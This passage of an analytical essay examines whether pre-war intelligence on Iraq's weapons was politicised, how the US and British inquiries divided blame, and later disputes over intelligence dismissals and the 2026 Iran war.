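Rovner makes a stronger claim than Pillar, arguing that American and British analysts were candid about how little they knew until the middle of 2002, when leaders began pressing them to join a consensus for action. He writes in SMU's *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?* that leaders are most likely to apply such pressure when they have firmly committed to a policy and face substantial opposition at home. They then need the agencies' authority to win the argument. A Downing Street press officer, Daniel Pruce, proposed issuing the September dossier in the JIC's name because that "makes it more interesting to the media".

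Rovner's main evidence is how much the assessments changed. No earlier American estimate had put Iraq's chemical stockpile above 100 tonnes, but the NIE said it could be as large as 500. According to Rovner, the agencies based the higher figure on the size of Iraq's stockpile before the Gulf War, not on any new report. The NIE was also the first estimate to state outright that Iraq had biological weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) notes the same shift and finds it implausible that Cheney's visits, the rush and the Pentagon's rival analysis put no pressure on anyone. Even so, it says only that the shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

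Robert Jervis replies that the agencies largely held their views before anyone pressed them, and that intelligence services in countries opposed to the war shared those views. The dates support his first point. The CIA decided that the aluminium tubes were for centrifuges in April 2001, five months before the September 11 attacks, and Curveball's reports had begun to change its assessments in 2000. The foreign services' agreement is weaker evidence, because some of them relied on the same sources, and the French and Germans had doubts about the mobile laboratories. Still, the French believed that Iraq had something to hide, and Washington could not have pressured them into believing it.

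James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation went further than Jervis. He read the Senate report as showing that decades of neglect had left the agencies short of resources and human sources, a weakness that no single administration had caused.

Rovner and Jervis disagree less than they seem to. Rovner accepts that analysts already suspected Iraq of keeping some weapons, and Jervis's dates explain the agencies' beliefs better than their increased certainty by October 2002. Pressure is one explanation for that increase, but the drafters were also in a hurry, and there was new evidence. The larger stockpile estimate rested partly on sightings of tanker trucks that spring, so nobody simply invented it to please the White House. The British had received new reports over the summer, including the one behind the 45-minute claim.

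Rovner is more persuasive about what happened after the autumn. Once the agencies had published their conclusions, revising them would have meant admitting publicly that they had been wrong, just as their governments were using those conclusions to justify a war. This would help explain why months of fruitless inspections made so little difference. The effect is hard to separate from ordinary stubbornness, though, since the JIC had warned before the inspectors arrived that Iraq might hide things from them. On this evidence, political pressure probably made the wording firmer and the agencies less likely to reconsider, but it did not create the belief that Iraq had weapons.

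### Whether the intelligence drove the decision

Whether any of this analysis affected the decision to invade is a separate question, and Pillar thought it did not. Outside the Beltway's *Ex-CIA Official Faults Use of Data on Iraq* quotes his view that the weapons intelligence was flawed but "was not what led to the war".

The best-known document on the subject is the Downing Street memo, the minutes of a meeting Blair held on 23 July 2002. Matthew Rycroft, a foreign policy aide, wrote them for Sir David Manning, and the *Sunday Times* published them in 2005. PBS News Hour's *Text of Downing Street Memo* (2005) reproduces the minutes, in which the chief of SIS, Sir Richard Dearlove, reports on his recent talks in Washington. He says that Bush wanted to remove Saddam and would justify this by "the conjunction of terrorism and WMD". The next sentence reads: "But the intelligence and facts were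 being fixed around the policy."

"Fixed" could mean faked, as many readers have taken it, or it could mean that officials were collecting whatever supported a policy they had already chosen. In the sentence, Rycroft summarises Dearlove's impression of what Americans had told him, without naming any assessment that anyone had altered. Sceptics quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *What the 'Downing Street' memos show* called the memos vague and said the press had widely reported the memos' general conclusions at the time.

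The rest of the minutes make it unlikely that the attendees thought the weapons did not exist. The head of the armed forces said the military were still asking what would happen if Saddam used them on the first day of the war, and Manning and the defence secretary added that he could also use them on Kuwait or Israel. But the Foreign Secretary, Jack Straw, said the case for war was "thin", because Saddam was not threatening his neighbours and had less capability than Libya, North Korea or Iran. The attendees nevertheless agreed to work on the assumption that Britain would join any military action.

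The memo is therefore better evidence about the decision than about the analysis. In it, a senior British official concluded, more than two months before the NIE, that Washington regarded war as inevitable. Other facts support that conclusion. The White House did not ask for the NIE, and according to an account quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read all of it at the time. The three Democratic senators cite notes that Rumsfeld's staff took on the afternoon of 11 September 2001, which record him wondering whether to hit Saddam as well as Osama bin Laden.

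An article in the Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* objected that Pillar's claim was explosive and needed far more factual support. The objection is reasonable, because Bush's early wish to remove Saddam does not show that he would have acted on it whatever the agencies told him. He had also been receiving intelligence on Iraq long before the NIE, and leaders who act on a belief without waiting for a formal estimate may still have got that belief from the agencies.

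The intelligence could also have mattered without changing Bush's mind. Congress had to authorise force, and many members voted for it because of the weapons claims. Blair depended on those claims even more. At the July meeting his Attorney General told him that a desire for regime change was not a legal basis for war, and Blair said it would make a big difference, politically and legally, if Saddam refused to let inspectors in. Without the weapons claims, Blair would have had no obvious case to put to the Commons.

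These possibilities lead to different conclusions about blame. If sincere but mistaken analysis persuaded Bush and Blair to go to war, the agencies bear much of the responsibility, and the leaders are at fault mainly for not questioning the analysis. If the leaders had first pressed the analysts to sound certain, they share the blame for the error, and their belief in the analysis is a weak excuse. If they would have invaded anyway, the agencies' mistakes did not cause the decision, and the leaders have to defend it with their real reasons. The agencies would still have to answer to the legislators and voters they misinformed, who had no prior decision to justify.

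The evidence fits a mixture of these. For Bush, the intelligence looks more like a justification for war than a cause of it, though nobody can rule out that a firm report of no weapons would have stopped him. For Blair, it was closer to a requirement for going to war. Leaders in neither country were simply reacting to an alarming assessment.

### The dismissals of 2025 and 2026

In 2002, analysts who displeased officials might have faced hostile questions or a request that they be reassigned, but under the second Trump administration some lost their jobs. In January 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which produces NIEs, whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. A yes would have supported using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, a wartime law. Curlee, who by then worked on the National Security Council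 staff, relayed the request.

The council concluded that the gang had not come at the Venezuelan government's direction. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, denounced the finding, and her chief of staff pressed the council's acting chairman to "rethink" it. He refused, and in May 2025 Gabbard fired him and another senior analyst. Curlee writes that the administration later dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency over bomb damage assessments that contradicted the president.

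The administration says it is removing politics from intelligence. When Gabbard revoked 37 security clearances in August 2025, she accused the holders of the "politicization or weaponization of intelligence". One of them, who had worked in intelligence for 41 years, writes in The Steady State's *Purged by Tweet* that she also accused them of mishandling information and breaking analytic standards that she did not specify. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, withdrew 19 finished papers on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, saying they had failed to meet standards of objectivity.

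Curlee accepts that Ratcliffe's review of the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference found real faults, including a rushed timetable and the use of a dossier that senior analysts had objected to. But she thinks reviewing the assessment did not also require a grand jury investigation of the former CIA director. Politicisation can start with analysts too. Middle East Forum's *The Intelligence Community Fails on Iran* accuses the drafters of a 2007 estimate of redefining Iran's nuclear programme to block a policy they disliked.

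A government that was only correcting bias would sometimes punish people for telling it what it wanted to hear. Curlee reports no such case, but she is a critic and may have chosen examples that support her view. Also, not every departure involves an unwelcome judgment. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) reports that, according to a source, staff dismissed from the same office under Gabbard's acting successor, Bill Pulte, had no tasks or only outdated ones. The case of the council's acting chairman is much clearer. His superiors asked him to reconsider a conclusion, he declined, and they removed him. The Senate committee had looked for that sequence in 2003 and did not find it.

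### The Iran war and the meaning of an intelligence failure

In February 2026 Trump decided to go to war with Iran. In *When Warning Loses to Permission*, published in Just Security in June, Brian O'Neill argues against calling what followed an intelligence failure. In his account the agencies warned of regional risks, including the vulnerability of the Strait of Hormuz, and were open about how little they knew of Iran's nuclear timetable. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told Trump that force could quickly shatter Iran's military and might bring down its government. Trump went ahead even though Ratcliffe reportedly called the idea of regime change "farcical" and Secretary of State Marco Rubio dismissed it in cruder language.

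O'Neill calls this "permission capture". The analysis can be sound and available, but it loses influence because the president gives more weight to people who make action sound easy. O'Neill says the pattern continued during the war, when the White House claimed that Iran's military was being decimated while leaked assessments described serious but incomplete damage.

O'Neill rejects the more forgiving reading that Trump faced a contested picture and made a defensible judgment that turned out badly. O'Neill argues that most of Trump's senior security officials had rejected regime change outright. The agencies' analysis seems to have been less categorical. According to RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, the CIA reportedly judged weeks before the strikes that hardliners might replace Iran's supreme leader, but presented this as one of several possibilities. RUSI also suggests that the almost bloodless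 capture of Venezuela's president in January had raised Trump's expectations.

Curlee, writing about the same war, says the White House seemed blindsided when Iran closed the strait, and attributes such surprises to officers who had learned from the dismissals to keep quiet. She and O'Neill cannot both be right about Hormuz, unless the warning was written but never reached the president with any force. O'Neill relies largely on press accounts of White House meetings, and officials who talk to reporters after a war has gone badly have a motive to say they opposed it. Gabbard could have helped settle the matter under oath, but Asia Times notes that in her testimony to Congress she avoided the question of whether the agencies had agreed that Iran posed an imminent threat.

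If O'Neill is right, Trump has less of an excuse than Bush had, because Trump's advisers told him that the plan would not work, while Bush's agencies told him with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. If Curlee is right, the agencies should have given a warning and did not, but the officials who had punished earlier warnings would share the responsibility.

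## How the inquiries divided the blame

Neither government was eager to investigate why it had relied on such poor intelligence. In Britain, the Commons rejected opposition motions for an independent inquiry in June, July and October 2003. The Iraq Inquiry records that Blair could no longer refuse one once Bush had decided to set up his own. Blair appointed Lord Butler's committee on 3 February 2004, and Bush created the Robb–Silberman Commission on 6 February. On 12 February the Senate Intelligence Committee, which had been investigating since June 2003, split its work into two phases. By then, politicians in both countries had largely settled what investigators would examine that year, which in Washington did not include how Bush and his officials had used the intelligence.

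Three British inquiries had reported before Butler's. They were conducted by the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, the Intelligence and Security Committee and Lord Hutton, a judge. The Intelligence and Security Committee criticised the missing caveats, and Hutton rejected the allegation that the government knowingly embellished the September dossier. All four inquiries reported before September 2004, when SIS withdrew a large part of the intelligence behind the dossier, although Butler's committee already knew that SIS doubted several of its own sources.

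The later inquiries had different remits, and their verdicts largely followed from them.

| Inquiry | What it examined | What it left out | Whom it faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, July 2004 | How US agencies collected, analysed and shared intelligence | Leaders' use of it | Analysts, collectors and managers up to Tenet, and the CIA above all |
| Butler, July 2004 | British collection, assessment and use of intelligence on such weapons in several countries | Whether the war was right | The JIC and SIS, but no individual |
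| Robb–Silberman, March 2005 | US intelligence on Iraq and other countries | Leaders' use of it | The agencies |
| Senate "Phase II", 2006 to 2008 | Officials' statements, Iraqi exiles' information, two Pentagon offices | Why officials went beyond the intelligence | Bush, Cheney and other officials, on particular claims |
| Chilcot, July 2016 | British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009 | Whether the war was legal | Blair, other ministers, the JIC and SIS |

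### Who could see what

Of these bodies, only the Senate committee could issue subpoenas. It had nine Republican and eight Democratic members, and its staff included many former intelligence analysts. The staff interviewed more than 200 people and received over 30,000 pages in answer to nearly 100 requests. They tried to ignore what searchers had found in Iraq until they had finished analysing the pre-war material, so that they would see that material as the original analysts had. But they never saw the president's daily briefs.

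The Robb–Silberman Commission had no power to compel evidence, but it read articles from the daily brief, according to its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*. Bush had chosen its nine members. *Iraq Intelligence and Nuclear Evidence* (2004) lists them, including the co-chairmen, the appeals court judge Laurence Silberman and the former Democratic senator Charles Robb, as well as Senator John McCain and a former deputy director of the CIA. Access to the most sensitive papers in Washington therefore depended on the president's consent, not on legal powers. He granted access to a commission that, in its own words, was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence".

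The two British inquiries were committees of privy counsellors, senior public figures who can read secret papers on confidential terms. Neither could compel witnesses. Butler, a former Cabinet Secretary, sat with Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant; Lord Inge, a former head of the armed forces; and two MPs, Labour's Ann Taylor and the Conservative Michael Mates. Both MPs had already reported on the dossier as members of the Intelligence and Security Committee, which Taylor chaired. The committee Chilcot later led saw much more than Butler's had. It read the minutes of 26 Cabinet meetings, the Cabinet Secretariat's notebooks and Blair's private notes to Bush, and it questioned ministers and officials in public.

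### The American reports and the agencies

In its 2004 report, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence asked whether analysts' judgments were reasonable given the evidence of the time, not just whether they were correct. It noted that an analyst can work meticulously and still reach a completely false conclusion, or work carelessly and be right. The committee found that most of the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting", and that the agencies had failed to explain the uncertainties to policymakers.

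The senators also blamed every level of management, up to Tenet, for not pressing analysts to question their assumptions. They accused the CIA of abusing its position by keeping information from other agencies. They also criticised the agencies for having no agent inside Iraq reporting on its weapons after 1998. A CIA officer told the staff that it takes "a rare officer" to go into such a country and survive scrutiny for long. The committee replied that if such officers were rare at the CIA, the problem was the agency's aversion to risk, not a lack of money.

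These findings helped Bush because, if the agencies had not explained the doubts to policymakers, he could say that he had not known about them. Five Republican members, led by Saxby Chambliss, added that because Tenet had not known about the dispute over the aluminium tubes until September 2002, he might have given the president only the CIA's view. Pat Roberts, the chairman, went further and wrote that Bush had based his decision on "what he got from the Intelligence Community". But Roberts had not seen the daily briefs, so he could not know exactly what Bush had got.

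Every member voted for the report, and Roberts said he had made more than 200 changes at the Democrats' request. John D. Rockefeller, the senior Democrat, called it "absolutely first-rate" in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004). He also complained that the committee had "relegated" the main question, the administration's exaggeration of the intelligence, to a second phase. His complaint was fair, but the Democrats on the committee had also voted for the two phases. The committee's terms of reference also did not include how well it had overseen the agencies before the war.

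The committee's members agreed that the CIA had failed, but the parties could not agree on two conclusions about Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador whose story was being used against the president. The CIA had sent him to Niger in 2002 to look into the uranium report, and he later accused the administration of lying. Republicans wanted the committee to conclude that his wife, a CIA employee, had suggested him for the trip, and that some of his public claims went beyond what he knew. Roberts said the Democrats accepted the facts but would not allow the conclusions, so he published them in his own additional views.

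The Robb-Silberman commission reached a similar verdict on the agencies but stated it more bluntly. The Arms Control Association quotes its finding that they were "dead wrong in almost all of [their] pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons. The association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* reports that some critics expected little of value from a commission whose mandate did not cover what policymakers had done. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* accused both the commission and the Senate committee of avoiding the question of whether Bush had misrepresented the intelligence.

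The narrow mandate does not make the commission's findings about the agencies wrong, but some people misused those findings to judge whether Bush had lied. Media Matters (2006), a liberal group that monitors the press, correctly objected to a columnist's claim that the commission had cleared him of lying. The commissioners could not have cleared him of something they were not allowed to investigate. The two chairmen did hint that leaders had duties of their own. The Washington Times (2005) reported their view that presidents must press the agencies harder, even at the risk of seeming to bring politics into the process.

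### Four years to reach the leaders

On the day the Senate committee published its first report, Roberts called the second phase one of his top priorities. By the spring of 2005, according to The Nation, he was saying an inquiry into the administration's use of the intelligence would be pointless. Crail reports that the parties also disagreed about the inquiry's scope and its rules for requesting documents and interviewing officials. On 1 November 2005 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, used a rare procedure to force the Senate into a closed session over the delay, and the parties then set up a group of six senators to plan the work.

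The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence released its reports in stages. In September 2006 it issued *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* and a report on information from the Iraqi National Congress, and in May 2007 it issued another. The comparison of leaders' statements with the intelligence did not appear until June 2008, after Democrats had won control of the Senate and Rockefeller had become chairman. By then voters had re-elected Bush, and he had seven months left in office.

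Congressional sources told Crail's magazine that Roberts had used a separate Pentagon investigation as an excuse to delay the part of the inquiry on Douglas Feith's policy office. In February 2007, the Pentagon's investigators found that the office's rival assessments of Iraq and al-Qaeda were "inappropriate" but neither illegal nor unauthorised. In 2008, the Senate committee also criticised two senior officials, Stephen Hadley and Paul Wolfowitz, for failing to keep the agencies and the State Department informed about Pentagon meetings with a group of Iranians.

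The committee's 2008 comparison of officials' statements found several claims about terrorism unsupported, but it did not check the statements against the findings of the UN inspectors, who carried out more than 760 inspections at about 500 sites between November 2002 and February 2003. An official who repeated the October estimate in March 2003, ignoring the inspections, would still have passed the committee's test. In Crail's account, neither party complained about this limitation.

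### What Butler meant by "collective"

The Liberal Democrats refused to join Butler's committee because of its limited remit. At a press conference reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004), Butler replied that he had followed the model of Lord Franks's review of the Falklands War, which had not considered whether it was right to go to war either. The precedent explains the remit, but it did not help people who wanted the decision to invade examined. Butler had less than six months and also had to cover Libya, Iran, North Korea and the network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan.

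Lord Butler published much more intelligence than earlier inquiries had, including the relevant parts of three JIC assessments alongside the dossier, so that readers could compare them. His committee called the loss of the JIC's warnings "a serious weakness". It also thought the JIC should not have been the dossier's public author, because this meant that "more weight was placed on the intelligence than it could bear".

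Butler said that last mistake, associating the JIC so closely with the dossier, was a "collective" decision for which the committee's chairman, John Scarlett, should not bear personal responsibility. "Collective" was a reasonable description, since the JIC's members had agreed the text together. But the BBC's summary of the report, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, described any blame at all as collective.

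The broader use is much harder to defend, because different people made different mistakes. Blair signed the foreword. SIS kept a crucial report from the government's weapons specialists, and Butler agreed that the specialists' concerns had been justified. Scarlett was responsible for a text that left out the JIC's warnings. If all of these mistakes are collective, there is no accountability in Bovens's sense, because no one in particular has to explain them.

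Butler's committee also worried that Blair's informal way of working reduced "the scope for informed collective political judgement". By British convention, Cabinet ministers share responsibility for the government's main decisions and defend them in public, on the assumption that they had a real chance to discuss those decisions first.

Chilcot's team examined whether ministers had discussed Iraq policy together. The Cabinet committee on defence and overseas policy last met on Iraq in March 1999, four years before the invasion. By contrast, ministers held 46 meetings on terrorism and Afghanistan between 11 September 2001 and January 2002. Iraq came up at 26 Cabinet meetings in the year before the war, but ministers discussed policy in substance at only five of them. Chilcot's team listed 11 points at which a small group of ministers should have discussed the next step, using written advice.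 One concerned Blair's approach to his September 2002 meeting with Bush. Blair had written to Bush in July that "I will be with you, whatever". Only Downing Street officials saw that note before he sent it. The Foreign Secretary received a copy afterwards, but the Defence Secretary did not.

Blair told the inquiry that the Cabinet had discussed Iraq "again and again and again" and that everyone understood the options. Lord Turnbull, the Cabinet Secretary at the time, rejected the common charge of "sofa government". He said Blair had worked with a professional group that included the right people, except for the development secretary, Clare Short. Chilcot, however, thought the group needed someone without a department's interest to defend, and suggested the Chancellor, the Deputy Prime Minister or Robin Cook, who was known to have doubts.

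### Chilcot's verdict and its price

Chilcot (2016), in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*, said that the government had presented its judgments about Iraq's weapons "with a certainty that was not justified". He said the intelligence and assessments behind the policy "were not challenged, and they should have been." He blamed both the intelligence assessors and the policymakers. He said the Joint Intelligence Committee should have objected to the wording of Blair's foreword, and that neither it nor the policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no banned weapons.

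Butler had identified part of the same failure 12 years earlier. He said his committee was "surprised" that nobody had re-evaluated the intelligence when inspectors kept finding so little. Chilcot, who had sat on that committee, said a formal reassessment should have been made. Butler's remit covered intelligence, so he could record the omission without saying what ministers should have done about it. Chilcot's remit covered the whole policy, and he knew by then how much of the intelligence SIS had withdrawn.

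An inquiry held so long after the event risked judging people by what was learned only later. Chilcot's team said its criticism of the foreword did not rely on hindsight, because it compared Blair's words with the JIC's papers of the time. That defence is sound for the foreword, but weaker for the criticism that people failed to imagine an Iraq without weapons, since almost nobody in any government had seriously considered that possibility.

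The most obvious complaint about the Chilcot inquiry was how long it took. Gordon Brown, Blair's successor, announced it in June 2009, and it lasted seven years. One of its members, the historian Sir Martin Gilbert, died before it finished. Some of the time went on negotiating the release of Blair's notes to Bush, and some on letting the people Chilcot meant to criticise reply before publication. Geoff Hoon, the former defence secretary, was still submitting a statement in April 2015. Those facing criticism therefore had a chance to respond, which the Senate committee had denied American officials in 2008, according to its Republican minority. But by the time Chilcot reported, Blair had been out of office for nine years.

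### Honesty, care and procedure

The verdicts sound contradictory partly because the inquiries applied different standards. An inquiry judges someone's honesty by what he believed when he spoke, and his care by whether he had good enough grounds and did enough to check them. It can also judge procedure, meaning whether the right people saw the evidence and had a chance to object. A surveyor who believes a roof is sound and tells a buyer so without going up to look has not lied, but the buyer can still hold him responsible when it leaks.

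Hutton's finding on the dossier was about honesty. In 2004 the Senate committee judged how carefully analysts and their managers had worked. In 2008 it checked the accuracy of leaders' statements against the intelligence, but this could not show whether a leader had lied or misread his briefing. Rockefeller still came close to alleging dishonesty. In a news release quoted in FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*, he said the administration had repeatedly "presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated or did not exist.

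Butler found no evidence of "deliberate distortion or of culpable negligence" in how officials had assessed the intelligence. The second finding clears them of carelessness serious enough to deserve personal blame, but it does not mean that they were careful, and the same report identifies many things they should have done better.

Blair treated the report mainly as a verdict on honesty. "No one lied. No one made up the intelligence," he told the Commons on the day it came out, and he said the argument about good faith should now end. He also accepted "full personal responsibility" for how the government had presented the issue and for any errors. Michael Howard, the Conservative leader, replied that the passage Blair relied on dealt only with whether anyone had knowingly embellished the dossier, and did not explain how the JIC's "qualified judgments became his unqualified certainties". Blair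 pointed out that Howard had supported the war and called it necessary and just as recently as March. That was a good answer to the charge that he had tricked Howard into supporting him, but it did not explain what had happened to the caveats.

Howard had noticed that belief in the weapons differs from belief about the evidence. Blair could have sincerely thought that Iraq had weapons and still have misdescribed how strong the intelligence was. When he wrote that the intelligence had established the matter "beyond doubt", he made a claim about the evidence. Chilcot's team said it was not questioning Blair's belief, but it also said that the foreword's wording, which rested on what he believed and not on what the JIC had judged, was a "deliberate selection". The inquiry chose not to pursue whether Blair had been honest about the evidence, so it did not find that he had lied or that he had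 been honest.

Chilcot did establish that Blair claimed more than the assessments supported and did not have them re-examined when the inspectors found so little. Blair has a partial defence. Downing Street had asked, through Scarlett, for the JIC's views on the foreword and expected to hear about any problem. When nobody objected, he had some reason to think the wording was acceptable. But he had also read the warnings himself, and he could see without expert help that "limited" evidence cannot put something beyond doubt.

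The Cabinet's last meeting before the invasion shows that procedure can fail even when nobody lies. On 7 March 2003 Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General, wrote to Blair that there was a reasonable case for war without another UN resolution, but that a court might well disagree. Six days later he concluded that the better view was that war would be lawful. On 17 March the Cabinet received a short statement of the legal basis and none of the opposing arguments. None of the ministers who had read the earlier advice asked why his view had changed. Chilcot's team found that the Cabinet had not been misled, but that ministers should have known about the legal uncertainties when making such a grave decision.

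A dispute in the Senate report shows how hard it can be to tell whether an official was dishonest or careless. In February 2003 Tenet testified that the agencies had told the UN inspectors everything they knew about the 105 suspect sites they considered most important. Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin wrote that the CIA's own classified records showed it had shared nothing on 29 of them. A member of the committee repeatedly asked Tenet to correct his testimony. On 6 March, two weeks before the invasion, he and Condoleezza Rice repeated the claim in letters to senators. The CIA later admitted that it had shared nothing on 21 of the sites by the time the inspections ended. Tenet may have believed what he said in February, but by March he had been warned, and his own agency held the records that contradicted him.

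## What happened to the people responsible

Tenet left the CIA on 11 July 2004, two days after the Senate committee published its first report. He had announced his resignation in June, citing personal reasons (Toledo Blade, 2004). His deputy and temporary successor, John McLaughlin, told reporters that the agency's judgments on Iraq "were not unreasonable when they were made", but accepted that it could have done better. In December Bush gave Tenet the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the highest civilian honour in the United States. Tenet may have wanted to leave before the criticism arrived, but Bush did not dismiss him, and the medal makes it hard to call his departure a punishment.

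Blair's government promoted John Scarlett, naming him the next chief of SIS in May 2004 while Butler's committee was still examining the dossier he had been responsible for. In the statement that the Acronym Institute reproduces, Butler said he realised the report might provoke calls for Scarlett to withdraw, but he hoped Scarlett would not, because the committee had a high regard for his abilities and record. Scarlett ran SIS until 2009. There is a case for not ending a long career over one document, but the government did not wait for the review it had commissioned, so Butler's findings could affect the choice only if ministers were willing to reverse it.

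Two Army analysts had wrongly rejected the idea that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets. *Analysts Behind Iraq Intelligence Were Rewarded* (Pincus, 2005) reported that both had received performance awards in each of the previous three years. They worked for the National Ground Intelligence Center, one of three agencies that the Robb–Silberman Commission singled out for criticism. The Pentagon said the awards recognised the analysts' overall contributions in each year, according to CBS News' *Intel Failures Analysts Rewarded*. That is plausible, since analysts work on many subjects, but the awards suggest that the mistake did not count heavily against them, even after the invasion.

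Three people at the BBC lost their jobs over a report that accused the government of misusing intelligence. In May 2003 Andrew Gilligan, a BBC reporter, said on the radio that the government had probably known the 45-minute claim was wrong when it put it in the dossier. His source was David Kelly, whose death led to the Hutton Inquiry. Hutton called the allegation unfounded and criticised the BBC's editors and governors. The chairman, Gavyn Davies, resigned on the day Hutton reported, and the director-general, Greg Dyke, and Gilligan resigned within two days. Hutton was right about the allegation, because nobody has shown that the government knew the claim was wrong. But Gilligan had also reported that people in intelligence were unhappy with the dossier, and less than six months after Hutton's report, Butler found that Brian Jones and his staff had good reason to be unhappy with it.

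Three British ministers resigned before the invasion because they opposed it: Robin Cook, John Denham (Home Office) and Lord Hunt (health). Denham and Hunt later returned to government, but Cook died in 2005 without holding office again. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, also resigned. Butler's committee took evidence from her and concluded that she had disagreed with the government about the law, not the intelligence.

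Bush won re-election in November 2004 with about 51% of the vote, and Blair's Labour Party won the May 2005 general election with about 35% and a reduced majority.

### Attempts to sanction Blair

After Chilcot reported in July 2016, some MPs wanted the Commons to pass judgment on Blair. The motion *Committee On Conduct Of Former Hon. Members Of The House* (Amess, 2016) proposed a select committee that could "seek redress" against former members, but only ten MPs signed it.

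Alex Salmond of the Scottish National Party tried again on 30 November, with supporters from seven parties. His motion, recorded with the debate in Hansard's *Chilcot Inquiry and Parliamentary Accountability* (2016), asked the House to recognise that Chilcot had provided "substantial evidence of misleading information" from Blair and others. Salmond also wanted an existing Commons committee to compare Blair's public statements with his private letters to Bush, examine how he had presented the intelligence, and recommend ways to prevent a repetition. The motion would not have punished Blair. MPs rejected it by 439 votes to 70. Seven Labour members and six Conservatives supported it, while 158 Labour members and 271 Conservatives voted against.

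The minister who replied, Chris Skidmore, said the inquiry had been exhaustive and the government saw no merit in another. Hansard records him quoting Chilcot's evidence from four weeks earlier, in which Chilcot absolved Blair "from a personal and demonstrable decision to deceive Parliament or the public". Salmond read out what Chilcot had said next, that Blair's case had been "an exercise in advocacy, not an exercise in sharing a crucial judgment". Chilcot had also said that the evidence at the time was objectively not enough to support a belief in an imminent threat to the United Kingdom.

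Kenneth Clarke, a Conservative who thought the invasion catastrophic, objected that pursuing Blair personally would start a party quarrel and distract from improving how Cabinets make such decisions. Salmond replied that future prime ministers would be more careful if Parliament checked a prime minister's statements afterwards. Clarke was probably right about the quarrel, since another minister admitted that a motion less directed at Labour might have won more votes. But Clarke's approach left nobody to decide whether Blair had misled the House. David Cameron, then prime minister, had said in July that it was up to the people concerned to read the report and "explain why they did what they did", but a voluntary explanation does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability.

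A former Iraqi general, Abdulwaheed Al Rabbat, wanted to bring a private prosecution against Blair, Jack Straw and Lord Goldsmith for the crime of aggression, which covers planning or waging an aggressive war. A district judge refused to issue a summons, and Al Rabbat asked the High Court for permission to challenge the refusal. The Lord Chief Justice and Mr Justice Ouseley refused permission in *R (Al Rabbat) v Westminster Magistrates’ Court* (2017).

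The judges accepted that aggression is a crime under international law. But the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had decided in 2006 that it is not a crime under English law. Only Parliament can create a new offence, and it had deliberately left aggression out of a 2001 Act on international crimes. The International Criminal Court could not take the case either, because it had no power to try aggression committed before 26 June 2017. The judges saw some force in the argument that a crime nobody can prosecute undermines the rule of law, but said this was a matter for Parliament. They did not consider whether the three men had a case to answer, because that would be unfair if the crime did not exist in English law.

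The general's lawyers, in Prospect's *As lawyers in the case against Tony Blair* (2017), wrote that the court had "confirmed that there is to be no accountability", but the ruling closed only one route to accountability. The charge was a poor fit for the intelligence failure because a court trying it would have considered mainly whether the invasion was lawful. A leader who told the public how weak his evidence was could still be guilty of starting an unlawful war.

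### Taking responsibility in words

In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observes that political leaders who "take responsibility" for failures typically suffer few consequences, and that the gesture often cuts short the search for anyone else at fault. The Belfer Center recalls that John F. Kennedy took "sole responsibility" for the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Kennedy stayed in office, and his CIA director, Allen Dulles, left later that year.

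Blair's acceptance of responsibility in July 2004 (Hansard, 2004) comes close to Thompson's description. He first said that nobody should blame the intelligence services for any mistakes. He remained prime minister for almost three years afterwards. On the day Chilcot reported in July 2016, he again took full responsibility for any mistakes, "without exception or excuse". He expressed sorrow and regret but maintained that he had been right to remove Saddam.

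Bush (2005), in *Remarks to the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars*, said he was responsible for the decision to invade, which he called right, and for "fixing what went wrong" with the intelligence. Media Matters pointed out that he did not accept responsibility for the intelligence failures. A leader who takes responsibility for a decision he still defends admits no fault, and may even be claiming credit.

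Thompson argues in *Restoring Responsibility* that taking responsibility is more than a ritual when other people respond with sanctions, even informal ones such as public blame. Blair faced sanctions of this kind. He had to answer Chilcot's questions in public, and the war has damaged his reputation ever since, so he did not escape accountability altogether. Bush also lost public support over the war, but no inquiry questioned him in public about the intelligence.

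### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say that any one of them is morally responsible for the result. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) called this "the problem of many hands". People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known little about the mistake, or by blaming everyone equally, which makes an official who objected as guilty as one who did not.

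The foreword to the September dossier shows how each person's share of blame can shrink when several people are involved, since Alastair Campbell, Scarlett and Blair all had some grounds for pointing to someone else. Hasan (2010), in *Iraq inquiry*, recalled that Campbell told a Commons committee in June 2003 that Scarlett had written the entire document. Scarlett told the Chilcot Inquiry that the foreword was Blair's, but The Independent reported that Scarlett had seen it and made several changes. According to The Independent, Campbell later told the same inquiry that he had drafted the foreword himself and that Blair had "almost certainly" rewritten it. Scarlett had also claimed that he could not have changed the foreword, which Campbell rejected. Blair had expected to hear from the JIC if anything was wrong.

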